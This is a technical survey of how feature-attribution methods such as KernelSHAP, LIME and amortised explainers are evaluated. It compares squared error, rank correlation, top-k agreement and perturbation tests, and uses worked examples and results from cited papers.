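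Their argument about scale is stronger. The scores of an additive method, such as KernelSHAP, add up to a change in the model's output. Local permutation importance replaces one feature's value with values from other rows of the data and records the average change in the output, so its scores need not add up to any particular value. Squared error between the two would mix differences in scale with differences in content, and ranks remove the differences in scale. In their experiments on simple models with known feature effects, local permutation importance did best by Spearman correlation, while LIME did best by cosine and Euclidean similarity.

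Schwarzschild and colleagues avoided squared error for a similar reason. They trained models so that different attribution methods would agree about them, but only some of those methods constrain the sum of the scores. They rewarded a mixture of Spearman and Pearson correlation between the scores, because either can be low when the other is high.

Two attributions can measure different things even after differences in scale are removed. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two features is present, plus 0.4 if a third feature is present. With all three present, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Removing one feature at a time gives effects of 0, 0 and 0.4, because each of the first two can stand in for the other. The Spearman correlation between these attributions is −1, although both are exact.

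*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) uses Kendall's tau to compare attributions based on two different value functions. The method scores how much each retrieved document contributes to a search engine's written answer, so that publishers can be paid. A language model splits the answer into key points and grades how well each document supports each point. The value of a set of documents is the average, over the key points, of the best support any document in the set provides. This allows exact Shapley values to be computed without going through all the sets. For the reference, the search engine instead writes a new answer from every subset of the six documents, and a language model grades each answer as a whole.

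MaxShapley reached a τ_b above 0.5 with the reference on two of three question-answering datasets, HotPotQA and MuSiQUE, using less than 6% of the reference's tokens. KernelSHAP needed seven to nine times as many tokens as MaxShapley to reach the same correlation. Agreement was only moderate on the third dataset, MS MARCO. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means three quarters of the pairs are in the same order as in the reference, or 11 to 12 of the 15 pairs among six documents.

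Kendall's tau is only a partial test here, because it measures order and payments also depend on shares. If two documents deserve 90% and 10% of the credit, an attribution of 51% and 49% has a perfect rank correlation but would greatly underpay the first publisher. Patel and colleagues also compare the top documents with human labels of relevance, but those labels don't show shares either.

### Unimportant features

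Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues acknowledge that rank correlation suffers when a dataset has many unimportant features, since their order can vary at random. They did not think this had distorted their own results, because at least one method usually had an average correlation above 0.4. With more features, the effect can be severe. Suppose a model has 100 features and an attribution puts the top three in exactly the right places but orders the other 97 at random. The expected sum of squared rank differences for a random order of n features is n(n² − 1)/6, which is 152,096 for 97 features. The same expression for all 100 is 166,650, so

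expected ρ = 1 − 152,096/166,650 ≈ 0.09

Suppose another attribution puts the top three features last and the other 97 in the right order. The three features each move 97 places and the others move three places each. The squared differences add up to 29,100, so the Spearman correlation is 0.83. The first attribution would be much more useful for finding the most important features, and the second would be badly misleading.

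Top-k agreement addresses this by ignoring everything below a cut-off. Other measures keep the full ranking and give more weight to the top. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), which ranks the internal components of language models, uses a weighted Kendall's tau from Vigna. The weight of each pair of features is the sum of 1/rank for both features in both rankings. Rank-biased overlap averages the overlap between the top one, top two, top three and so on, with weights that shrink by a constant factor p at each step. The table shows these measures for the two attributions, with expected values for the first.

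| Measure | Top three right, others random | Top three last, others right |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Weighted Kendall's tau | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Top-10 agreement | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Top-3 agreement | 1 | 0 |

Giving more weight to the top ranks does not guarantee a sensible result. The weighted tau is still higher for the second attribution, partly because it also gives large weights to the features that this attribution wrongly puts at the top, and most of those are in the right order among themselves. Top-10 agreement is also higher for the second attribution. Only top-3 agreement separates the two sharply, because its cut-off matches the number of important features, which an evaluator would not normally know in advance.

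Top-k agreement also does not measure order within the top k, and it is very sensitive to near-ties at the cut-off. If the third and fourth features have almost equal scores, a tiny error can reduce top-3 agreement from 1 to 0.67. Reporting agreement at several values of k shows whether a result depends on the cut-off, but loses the convenience of a single number.

Weighted measures avoid a sharp cut-off but require a choice of weights. *A General Class of Weighted Rank Correlation Measures* (2020) defines a family of variants of Spearman correlation that emphasise the top ranks. *Detect influential points of feature rankings* (2023) criticises common schemes for fixing the weights without regard to the data. With weights of 1 divided by the rank, for example, the second feature always counts half as much as the first, whether its score is nearly equal or a hundred times smaller. The paper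 proposes weights that adapt to the data. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) converts the absolute scores to shares of their total and uses those shares in weighted versions of the Kendall and Spearman distances. This keeps unimportant features from dominating, but it makes the measure depend on magnitudes, and ignoring them was the appeal of rank correlation.

Another option is to report order and scores separately. *RankingSHAP* (2024), which explains how models rank search results, adds up the absolute differences in rank for one measure and the absolute differences in score for another. It also computes both over only the top k features of the reference. With this restriction, an attribution could give a large score to an irrelevant feature without increasing the score error. The rank error would still reflect this if that feature pushed the important ones down.

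### Ties and near-ties

Spearman correlation and τ_b are both undefined if either attribution gives every feature the same score, because the ranks do not vary and the formulas divide by zero. In the two-feature model from earlier, the rank correlation between the equal split (0.3, 0.3) and the reference is therefore undefined. An evaluator can count such cases as 0 or leave them out, but leaving them out would overrate a method that returns constant scores for its hardest inputs.

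Near-ties are a more frequent problem. If three features score 0.301, 0.300 and 0.299, errors of 0.002 can reverse their order and change the Spearman correlation from 1 to −1. Schwarzschild and colleagues show two attributions whose scores have a Pearson correlation of 1, to machine precision, but whose rankings by absolute score differ greatly.

This sensitivity made some measures useless in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025), which tested whether small changes to a text could alter its LIME attribution. An attack succeeded if the similarity between the old and new attributions fell below a threshold. Almost every attack succeeded by Kendall's tau on every dataset, mostly because of LIME's own sampling noise rather than the change to the text. Spearman correlation was also too sensitive at similarity thresholds of 50% and 60%, which make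 it easier for an attack to succeed. Rank-biased overlap was not sensitive enough and recorded few successful attacks except at the most lenient threshold.

Treating small differences as ties can make the low ranks more stable. Patel and colleagues found that several methods gave tiny scores to irrelevant documents, which made the order at the bottom unstable. They set scores below 0.05 to zero for every method except their own, which did not spread small scores in this way. Such a cut-off introduces a discontinuity, since a score of 0.051 is kept but one of 0.049 becomes zero.

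### Noise in the reference

A noisy reference lowers the rank correlation of even a perfect attribution. Suppose two features have exact scores of 0.31 and 0.30, and the reference estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.01. The reference then puts them in the wrong order 24% of the time. An attribution with the exact scores gets a correlation of −1 when the reference order is wrong and 1 when it is right, for an average of 0.52. In the 100-feature example, suppose the exact scores of the lower 97 features all differ, but by far less than the noise. The reference then orders them almost at random, and an attribution with the exact scores has an expected Spearman correlation of about 0.09.

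Comparisons by expected MSE stay fair when the noise in the reference is independent and unbiased, but comparisons by rank correlation may not. One reason is that taking absolute values turns noise into bias. Suppose one feature has an exact score of 0.03, which the reference always matches. Another has an exact score of 0, but its reference score is equally likely to be 0.05 or −0.05. The second feature always ranks above the first by absolute score in the reference, so an attribution with the exact scores is always penalized for ordering this pair correctly.

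Noise in the reference limits the expected rank correlation an attribution can have with it. An evaluator can estimate this limit by computing two independent references and correlating them. If c is the average Spearman correlation between such references, no attribution made independently of the reference can have an expected correlation with it above √c. This follows from centring each list of ranks on zero and scaling it to length one, so that the Spearman correlation of two lists is their dot product. The expected correlation of a fixed attribution with the reference is then its dot product with the average reference list, which cannot exceed the length of that average list. The expected dot product of two independent references is c, and it equals the square of that length. If c is 0.64, for example, the limit is 0.8, and a method that scores 0.75 is already close to it.

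Patel and colleagues used a noisy reference. The language model that graded the answers gave mean scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that human readers considered equivalent. MaxShapley also matched the human labels of relevance better than the reference did on two of the three datasets. Error in the reference may therefore be part of the reason MaxShapley did not correlate perfectly with it.

Goldwasser and Hooker suggest checking which ranks the samples can actually establish. For two features whose sampled contributions have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, they estimate the number of samples needed for each as

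n = (z / (φ₁ − φ₂))² × (s₁² + s₂²)

where z is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. If both standard deviations are 0.3, a gap of 0.1 between the scores requires about 70 samples and a gap of 0.01 requires about 6,900. Their algorithm StableSHAP uses this formula to concentrate on close contests near the top. For one census record, it stopped after the initial 100 samples for marital status, which led by a wide margin, and spent more on features whose place was in doubt.

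Their tests suggest that only a small part of a ranking may be reliable. They explained a neural network's predictions for 30 applicants in the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features. For more than a quarter of the applicants, they could not confirm even the top feature at a 5% error rate. Allowing a 20% error rate raised the median number of confirmed ranks only from one to two. Confirming which features belong in the top five was easier than confirming their order. A second algorithm, which uses KernelSHAP and a more conservative test, could confirm the top-five set on all five of their datasets at a 10% error rate, but could not confirm the order on any.

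## When squared error and rank correlation disagree

Suppose a model has seven features, A to G, with exact Shapley values of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The table compares five flawed attributions against these values.

| Attribution | MSE | Spearman correlation | Top feature correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score doubled | 0.0504 | 1 | Yes |
| Zero for every feature | 0.0504 | Undefined | No |
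| Every score moved halfway to the average | 0.0075 | 1 | Yes |
| First two scores swapped | 0.0114 | 0.96 | No |
| Last four scores reversed | 0.0003 | 0.64 | Yes |

Doubling every reference score gives the same MSE as setting every score to zero, but the Spearman correlation is still perfect. The doubled scores still show which features matter, but they overstate how much each feature changed the output by a factor of two.

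The last two rows show the opposite problem. Reversing the last four features changes no score by more than 0.03, yet it lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.64. Swapping the first two puts the wrong feature at the top but lowers the correlation only to 0.96. The swap is 40 times worse by MSE, because its squared score errors add up to 0.08, compared with 0.002 for the reversal. But its squared rank differences add up to only 2, compared with 20 for the reversal, so the reversal is ten times worse by Spearman correlation.

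### Splitting the squared error

MSE has three parts, and Spearman correlation ignores two of them completely. Let ā and φ̄ be the average scores of the attribution and the reference, s_a and s_φ the standard deviations of their scores across features, and r the Pearson correlation between the scores. Then

MSE = (ā − φ̄)² + (s_a − s_φ)² + 2 s_a s_φ (1 − r)

This follows because the mean squared difference equals the square of the mean difference plus the variance of the differences. That variance is s_a² + s_φ² − 2r s_a s_φ, which rearranges into the last two terms.

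| Attribution | Difference in mean | Difference in spread | Correlation term | Pearson r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score doubled | 0.0204 | 0.0300 | 0 | 1 |
| Zero for every feature | 0.0204 | 0.0300 | 0 | Undefined |
| Every score moved halfway to the average | 0 | 0.0075 | 0 | 1 |
| First two scores swapped | 0 | 0 | 0.0114 | 0.81 |
| Last four scores reversed | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.995 |

If an attribution and its reference both satisfy the efficiency property, meaning that their scores add up to the change in the model's output, they have the same average and the first term is zero. KernelSHAP and permutation sampling satisfy this property, so they could not produce the doubled scores, but LIME or an amortised explainer could produce something similar. Adding the same amount to every score restores the correct total. This correction never raises the MSE or changes the order of the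 signed scores, though it can change their order by absolute value.

The second term can remain large after this correction. An amortised explainer trained with squared error tends to predict the average score of cases it cannot tell apart, so its scores vary less than the reference scores do. The third row of the table is an extreme case, with half the correct spread and a perfect order. Independent sampling noise usually increases the spread, and it also lowers the correlation.

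The third term does concern the pattern of the scores, but Pearson and Spearman correlation weight the features differently. Features A and B account for 72% of the squared deviations of the reference scores from their mean. When ranks replace the scores, A and B account for 46%, the same share as F and G, which together contribute 0.03 to the output.

### When a low MSE guarantees the order

Large errors can leave the order intact, but an attribution needs some minimum amount of error to get the order wrong. Suppose two features have reference scores that differ by g. To put them in the wrong order, or to tie them, an attribution has to close that gap. The least squared error that does so comes from moving each score by g/2, to the midpoint. This adds 2(g/2)² = g²/2 to the sum of squared errors, so

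MSE ≥ g²/(2d)

for any attribution that reverses the pair. The efficiency property does not raise this minimum, because one score goes up by as much as the other goes down.

| What the attribution must get right | Smallest relevant gap | Guaranteed if MSE is below |
|---|---|---|
| A first and B second | 0.20 | 0.0029 |
| Which three features are in the top three | 0.06 | 0.00026 |
| The whole order | 0.01 | 0.0000071 |

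The MSE must be 400 times lower to guarantee the whole order than to guarantee the top two places. Reversing the last four features gives an MSE of 0.00029, which together with the reference scores is enough to establish that A and B are in the right places. Exchanging the scores of A and B gives an MSE of 0.0114, four times the minimum for reversing them, because each score moves by the whole gap between them.

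The guarantee weakens as the number of features grows, because MSE averages one large error over all of them. With 100 features, two features 0.20 apart are guaranteed to keep their order only if the MSE is below 0.0002. A fixed MSE target is therefore a poor guide to order across datasets with different numbers of features. An evaluator with a reference could instead calculate the threshold for each input and report how many attributions have an MSE below it.

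A stricter condition is that no single score is wrong by as much as half the gap. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, use it to work out how many samples are needed. Their method ranks sentences by Shapley value and keeps the top K as context for a language model. A small network, trained for the purpose, supplies the value function. If Δ is the gap between the Kth and the next score, the method keeps the right K sentences with probability at least 1 − δ after

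m ≥ 8B² ln(2d/δ) / (Δ − 4ε)²

random orders. Here the value function lies between 0 and B, and ε is the largest error of the network's value for any set. The gap has to exceed 4ε for the result to apply.

In the seven-feature example, with B = 1, no error in the value function and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 1,130 orders to identify the top two features and about 451,000 to separate the sixth from the seventh. These are worst-case figures, and the method's default is only 50 orders. With ten sentences, the matching error bound at 50 orders is 0.49, which is so loose that it guarantees almost no ranking. This is partly because the bound treats each score separately, while a ranking depends on the differences between scores.

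### Errors that move together

If sampling noise raises two scores by the same amount, both are wrong but their order is right. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, turn this observation into a theory of when estimators do well on one measure and badly on the other. They consider estimators that work in m independent rounds. In each round, the estimator measures one contribution for every feature, meaning the change in output when that feature joins some set of others. The final score is the average of a feature's contributions, and it has no bias. For these estimators,

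expected MSE = (1/(dm)) Σ σᵢ²

where σᵢ² is the variance of feature i's contributions. It makes no difference whether the contributions of different features rise and fall together.

For order, it does. If φᵢ is greater than φⱼ, the probability that the estimates reverse them is approximately

Φ(−√m (φᵢ − φⱼ)/σᵢⱼ), with σᵢⱼ² = σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2 Cov(i, j)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Cov(i, j) is the covariance between the two features' contributions in the same round. Positive covariance makes σᵢⱼ smaller and mistakes rarer. To bound the chance of getting the top k wrong, Kolpaczki and colleagues add up these probabilities over every pair with one feature inside the top k and one outside.

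Suppose two features have exact scores of 0.30 and 0.20, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected MSE is 0.01 in every row of the table.

| Correlation between the two errors | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.200 | 31% |
| 0 | 0.141 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 1.3% |

Permutation sampling tends to produce negative covariance between features' contributions. The contributions in one order must add up to the total change in output, so when one feature gets more, the others together get less. Kolpaczki and colleagues propose Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS), which measures every feature against the same set. Each round picks a set size from 0 to d, the number of features, with every size equally likely, and draws a random set of that size. It then measures how much the output changes when each feature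 is added to the set, or removed if it is already there. This takes d + 1 model calls and yields one contribution per feature. Averaged over rounds, these contributions converge to the Shapley values.

The two-feature model from earlier, with outputs of 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, shows the difference. Its Shapley values are 0.35 and 0.25.

| Set drawn by CMCS | Probability | First feature's contribution | Second feature's contribution |
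|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| First only | 1/6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second only | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both features | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Permutation sampling can draw only the two middle rows, each with probability 1/2. Under both methods, each feature's contribution is equally likely to be 0.15 above or below its Shapley value, so the expected MSE after m rounds is 0.0225/m. But the correlation between the contributions is −1 for permutation sampling and 1/3 for CMCS. Under the normal approximation, the chance of the wrong order after 20 rounds is 6.8% for permutation sampling and 0.5% for CMCS.

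The three-part split of MSE explains where the extra error of CMCS goes. Its draws do not have to add up to 0.6, so two thirds of its expected MSE in this example comes from an error in the mean, which shifts both scores together and leaves their order alone. Restoring the correct total would cut its expected MSE from 0.0225/m to 0.0075/m. More generally, once an estimator of this type has the right total, its expected MSE becomes

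(1/(d²m)) Σ σᵢⱼ²

where the sum runs over all pairs of features. The same covariances then affect both MSE and order. Some of the disagreement between the measures therefore comes from comparing estimators without first correcting their totals. The rest remains, because MSE counts every pair equally while a top-k measure depends mostly on a few close pairs at the cut-off.

### Testing the theory

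Kolpaczki and colleagues tested their samplers on ten problems with 10 to 20 features each. In seven, the Shapley values measured how much each feature contributed to the accuracy of a random forest, which they retrained on every subset of features. In the other three, the values measured how much each feature contributed to single predictions by a tree model, an image classifier and a sentiment classifier. The problems were small enough to compute the Shapley values exactly, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs.

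The inclusion–exclusion error scores a chosen set of k features. Let c be the kth-highest reference score. The error is the smallest ε for which every chosen feature has a reference score of at least c − ε and every omitted feature has one of at most c + ε. In the seven-feature example, swapping A and B gives an error of 0.20 when k is 1, and reversing the last four features gives an error of 0.03 when k is 4. Unlike top-k agreement, this error stays small when the swapped features have nearly equal reference scores.

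Permutation sampling and CMCS had almost the same MSE, as the theory predicts, because one needs d model calls per round and the other d + 1. But CMCS had a clearly lower inclusion–exclusion error. In a separate comparison, Kolpaczki and colleagues measured the features against unrelated sets, then against different sets of the same size, and then against the identical set. The error fell at each step, which supports the covariance explanation. The largest improvement, however, came from then reusing the output for the shared set, which saved model calls.

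KernelSHAP and Stratified SVARM, an estimator that groups sets by size, were the two best methods by both squared error and rank correlation, but which one came first depended on the measure. An estimator that did well on one measure therefore usually did well on the other, and the choice of measure mattered more when comparing estimators that performed similarly.

Someone who needs only the top k features can also stop refining the scores of those that are clearly in or out. A version of CMCS does this by concentrating on the pairs of features it is most likely to have misplaced, and it halved the inclusion–exclusion error at larger budgets. Such a method leaves some scores imprecise by design, so judging it by MSE would penalize its main advantage.

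Another version, CMCS@K, samples only the two features on either side of the cut-off whose confidence intervals overlap most. It stops once no intervals overlap by more than a fixed tolerance. It needed 9% to 25% fewer model calls than the same procedure with separately sampled contributions. Covariance probably explains little of that reduction, because the stopping rule uses each feature's interval separately. Comparing two features takes three calls instead of four when they share a set, which would account for most of the reduction.

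The theory and the experiments concern the highest signed scores. Ranking by absolute score, which Kolpaczki and colleagues leave to future work, can reverse the role of covariance. If feature i has a positive score and feature j a negative one, comparing their sizes means comparing φᵢ with −φⱼ. The variance of that difference is σᵢ² + σⱼ² + 2 Cov(i, j), so positive covariance makes mistakes more likely.

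### Disagreements over single inputs

The two measures can also disagree about which inputs received bad attributions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues sorted the inputs in each of their four datasets by the actual MSE of the amortised attribution. They then averaged the Spearman correlation over the inputs with the lowest MSE, gradually adding those with higher MSE. On the census records and the Yelp reviews, the average correlation fell as they added inputs, so the measures broadly agreed. On the news articles and the ToxiGen texts, the measures did not agree, and some attributions had both a high MSE and a high Spearman correlation.

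Differences in scale between inputs could produce this pattern. Suppose a second input has reference scores a tenth as large as those of the seven-feature example, and an attribution ranks all seven features in reverse order. Its Spearman correlation is −1, but its MSE is only 0.0009. Swapping A and B in the original example gives an MSE 12 times as high, but a correlation of 0.96. Someone who used MSE to decide which of the two attributions to recompute would pick the one with the better order.

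The comparison between methods also depended on the measure. On the news articles and ToxiGen, replacing amortised attributions with sampled ones raised the MSE but left the Spearman correlation about the same or increased it. Mixtures of the two had a Spearman correlation close to that of the sampled attributions, or higher, so choosing the weights to minimise MSE did not noticeably harm the ranking. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the network that predicts which attributions are poor could be trained to predict Spearman correlation instead of MSE, or a combination of both.

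### Low MSE between unstable rankings

The most striking mismatch comes from comparing repeated runs of the same estimator. Yang (2026) explained a language model's classification of 500 Yelp reviews in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a doctoral dissertation that restates joint work from 2023. Yang ran KernelSHAP with 25 to 8,000 samples and permutation sampling with 25 orders, using five random seeds for each, and compared the results across seeds.

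| Estimator | Spearman between runs | Shared features in the top five | MSE between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.03 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.01 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.01 |

With 25 samples, KernelSHAP had the lowest MSE between runs, but the runs barely agreed on how to rank the words. This is probably because 25 samples are too few to determine a separate score for every word in a long review. The regression can then fit the samples with small scores throughout, and two lists of small scores have a low MSE whatever their order. With 200 samples, the number of samples is closer to the number of words, and regressions often give large, erratic coefficients when the two are close. That would explain why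 the MSE jumped to 0.82 while the rankings became slightly more stable.

Which method was most stable also depended on the rank measure. Permutation sampling had the most stable order overall, but KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples was slightly more consistent about the top five. Stability was also worse for longer texts and had dropped markedly by 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

For their Yelp results, Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained the same publicly available classifier and used KernelSHAP with roughly 8,000 calls as their reference. Two such references have a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with each other, so the expected correlation between an independent attribution and one of them is at most about 0.79. The paper's amortised attributions averaged only about 0.2, so noise in the reference cannot explain most of the shortfall. Adding twelve sampled orders for a fifth of the reviews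 raised the average above 0.3.

Yang also trained an amortised explainer and compared it with other methods, using one run of permutation sampling with 25 orders as the reference. The comparison covered two datasets, Yelp and MNLI. In MNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | MNLI: MSE | MNLI: Spearman | Yelp: MSE | Yelp: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second run of the reference method | 0.0190 | 0.75 | 0.0066 | 0.84 |
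| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.0995 | 0.17 | 0.0434 | 0.12 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.0773 | 0.35 | 0.0577 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.0254 | 0.60 | 0.0186 | 0.51 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.0125 | 0.74 | 0.0063 | 0.70 |
| FastSHAP, adapted to text | 0.1900 | 0.23 | 0.0079 | 0.18 |
| Yang's amortised explainer | 0.0096 | 0.42 | 0.0000045 | 0.61 |

The amortised explainer had the lowest MSE on both datasets, but KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples had a much higher Spearman correlation. The MSEs are too doubtful to establish a clear reversal. The amortised explainer's Yelp MSE of 0.0000045 cannot be on the same scale as the others. Two independent runs of the reference method differ by 0.0066, so each contains noise of about 0.0033. Any independent prediction should have a measured MSE of at least that much, and the Yelp figure is more than 700 times lower. The amortised explainer's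 MSE on MNLI is also doubtful because it is barely above the corresponding minimum of 0.0095.

Other rows show reversals without this problem. On Yelp, FastSHAP had less than half the MSE of KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples, but its Spearman correlation was only 0.18, compared with 0.51 for KernelSHAP. Increasing the number of KernelSHAP samples from 25 to 200 raised both its MSE and its Spearman correlation. On MNLI, every increase in the number of KernelSHAP samples improved both measures.

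Yang also masked the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. The amortised explainer did better than KernelSHAP with 200 samples but worse than KernelSHAP with 2,000 or 8,000. This result fits the Spearman correlations on MNLI but not the amortised explainer's first place by MSE. On Yelp, however, the amortised explainer had a higher Spearman correlation than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples. A masking test uses only the order of the scores, so a rank measure has an advantage in predicting its result.

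Yang concludes that a low MSE does not make an explanation reliable for users, and recommends reporting both measures because they provide different information. In a table caption in the same chapter, Yang calls Spearman correlation the main metric. The supporting statistics are weaker than the examples. Yang reports a correlation of −0.41 between MSE and ranking stability on Yelp, with p < 0.05, but describes it as not significant.

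### Agreement across many problems

Despite these mismatches, the same estimator may often score best on both kinds of measure. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) compared many estimators on 100 benchmark problems in *shapiq*, a software package for Shapley values and interactions between features, and scored each by MSE and Precision@5 (top-k agreement with k = 5). The problems included explaining single predictions, measuring how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy, and selecting models for an ensemble.

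The type of problem was a better guide to choosing a family of estimators than the evaluator's preferred measure, because the best estimator varied strongly with the problem while the same two families led by both measures. Regression methods like KernelSHAP did best at explaining single predictions. Methods that group sets by size did best at valuing training data, where larger sets tend to give better models, so size predicts much of the output. Muschalik and colleagues also found that the regression methods became less accurate when interactions among many features dominated.

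A high precision@5 is not very hard to get on small problems, though. Five features chosen at random from eight would score 0.63 on average, and five from 14 would score 0.36. Several of the benchmark problems have only eight features, so a high score there may reflect the short list of candidates more than the estimator's accuracy.

### Choosing a measure for a use

MSE suits uses that depend on the size of the scores, such as dividing payments among publishers or adding up scores to find the combined effect of all the features that describe someone's income. In the seven-feature example, swapping A and B gives an MSE of 0.0114. That is 38% of the 0.0300 from splitting the total equally, so the error is much more serious than it looks on its own.

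For a shortlist, the natural measure is top-k agreement, with k set to the length of the list. A lender that gives an applicant four reasons for refusing a loan needs the right four features, and each must have counted against the applicant. Also requiring the signs to match would catch a feature that helped the applicant. If several features are nearly tied for fourth place, the inclusion–exclusion error is a fairer measure, because any of them would be about equally accurate as the fourth reason.

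Some applications don't need the amounts. Chen, Hou and their co-authors trained their value function only to give useful sentences a Shapley value at least 0.15 higher than irrelevant ones, because computing accurate target values would have required too many calls to a language model. Comparing the resulting scores by MSE with the Shapley values of another value function would penalise them for not matching a scale they weren't trained to match.

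Spearman correlation over all the features is useful in fewer cases than its popularity suggests. It suits comparisons between attributions in different units, and cases where someone will use the full ranking, such as removing features one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked. With long inputs, unimportant features can dominate the correlation.

An estimator meant for general use has to serve all of these purposes, which is the best argument for Yang's advice to report both measures. The doubled scores and the reversed tail would each look perfect or nearly perfect on one of the two. Even both measures may be insufficient. Swapping A and B gives an MSE of 0.0114 and a Spearman correlation of 0.96, which a reader could easily accept even though top-1 agreement is zero.

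## The case for testing attributions on the model itself

MSE and rank correlation both need a reference, but anyone with access to the model can also check an attribution against the model itself. A perturbation test changes features of the input, runs the model again and checks whether the output moves as the attribution implies. If "not amazing" has the largest score in the pizza review, deleting it should move the classifier's output more than deleting a phrase with a score near zero. Supporters consider this more direct than using a reference, which can itself misdescribe the model. *RISE* (2018), which introduced two of the most popular perturbation tests for image classifiers, makes a similar argument against grading attributions by boxes that people draw around objects. The boxes show where the object is, but the model may have used something else in the image.

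These tests can also take less computation. Removing features one after another needs at most one model call per feature, while *Selective Explanations* used roughly 8,000 calls to compute each text reference. But the order of removal depends on the attribution, so each new method needs new calls, whereas the same reference can be reused for every method.

### Predicting the change in output

Let N be the set of all features. Removing the features in a set S lowers the model's output by

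Δ(S) = v(N) − v(N ∖ S)

where v is the value function and N ∖ S is the set of features that remain. Write a(S) for the sum of the attribution's scores for the features in S, which is the drop the attribution predicts. Two tests compare the predicted and actual drops over many sets:

infidelity = E[(a(S) − Δ(S))²]

faithfulness correlation = corr(a(S), Δ(S))

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced infidelity, for which lower is better. Their general version covers any change I to the input x of a model f:

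infidelity = E[(Σ Iᵢaᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

Here each score is an effect per unit of change in its feature. Squared error was chosen over an earlier correlation test because it is easier to optimise and can combine many kinds of change in one number. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use the correlation over sets of features of one fixed size. They sample the sets at random and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

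Infidelity has an implicit reference, although nobody has to compute it. The reference is the attribution with the lowest infidelity for a given way of changing the input. Because the measure is quadratic, any other attribution's infidelity is that minimum plus a weighted squared distance from the reference. Yeh and colleagues work out the reference in several cases.

| Change to the input | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
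|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | The gradient, which is the output's rate of change with each feature |
| Removing one feature at a time | Occlusion, which is the drop from removing each feature alone |
| Removing random sets, with KernelSHAP's weights | Shapley values |
| Moving every feature to the baseline at once | Any attribution with the efficiency property |

In the two-feature model from earlier, removing the first feature lowers the output by 0.5, removing the second lowers it by 0.4, and removing both lowers it by 0.6. When infidelity is measured using only single removals, the scores (0.5, 0.4) have an infidelity of zero, even though they add up to 0.9 rather than 0.6. Among attributions that add up to 0.6, the Shapley values (0.35, 0.25) have the lowest infidelity.

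If the evaluator uses KernelSHAP's weights and every attribution sums to the right total, infidelity equals the loss in KernelSHAP's regression up to a constant factor. Musco and Witter's result then implies that infidelity ranks attributions in the same order as MSE to exact Shapley values. An evaluator who prefers a different version of infidelity is in effect choosing a different reference.

### Removing features in order

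Many other tests use only the order of the scores. Let Sₖ be the k features with the highest scores.

| Test | Formula | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Sum of v(N ∖ Sₖ) for k = 1 to d | Low |
| Insertion | Sum of v(Sₖ) for k = 1 to d | High |
| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Average of v(N) − v(N ∖ Sₖ) for k = 0 to L | High |
| Comprehensiveness | v(N) − v(N ∖ Sₖ) | High |
| Sufficiency | v(N) − v(Sₖ) | Low |
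| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Average absolute change in output after adding noise to Sₖ | High |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | Average absolute change in output after adding noise to the other features | Low |

Deletion and insertion come from *RISE*. Each scores an attribution by the area under a curve of the model's output as features are removed or restored. If the attribution ranks the important features first, the deletion curve falls steeply and the area under it is small. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text models in which annotators marked the passages that support each answer. They were designed for rationales, which are sets of selected words without scores, but evaluators apply them to attributions by selecting the top k features.

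Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* that order-based tests cannot distinguish scores of (1, 2, 3) from scores of (1, 1.1, 100). Both give the same deletion curve, although only the second makes the third feature overwhelmingly important. The researchers propose two tests that also use the values of the scores. Soundness measures how far the high-scoring features are predictive, and completeness measures how many of the predictive features the attribution reveals.

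Even without a reference, we therefore still have to choose between judging the size of attributions and judging their order. Suppose the seven-feature model from earlier adds up the effects of its features, so that removing any feature lowers the output by that feature's Shapley value. The table gives infidelity for single removals and comprehensiveness for the top two features.

| Attribution | Infidelity | Faithfulness correlation | Deletion | Comprehensiveness |
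|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Every score doubled | 0.0504 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Every score moved halfway to the average | 0.0075 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
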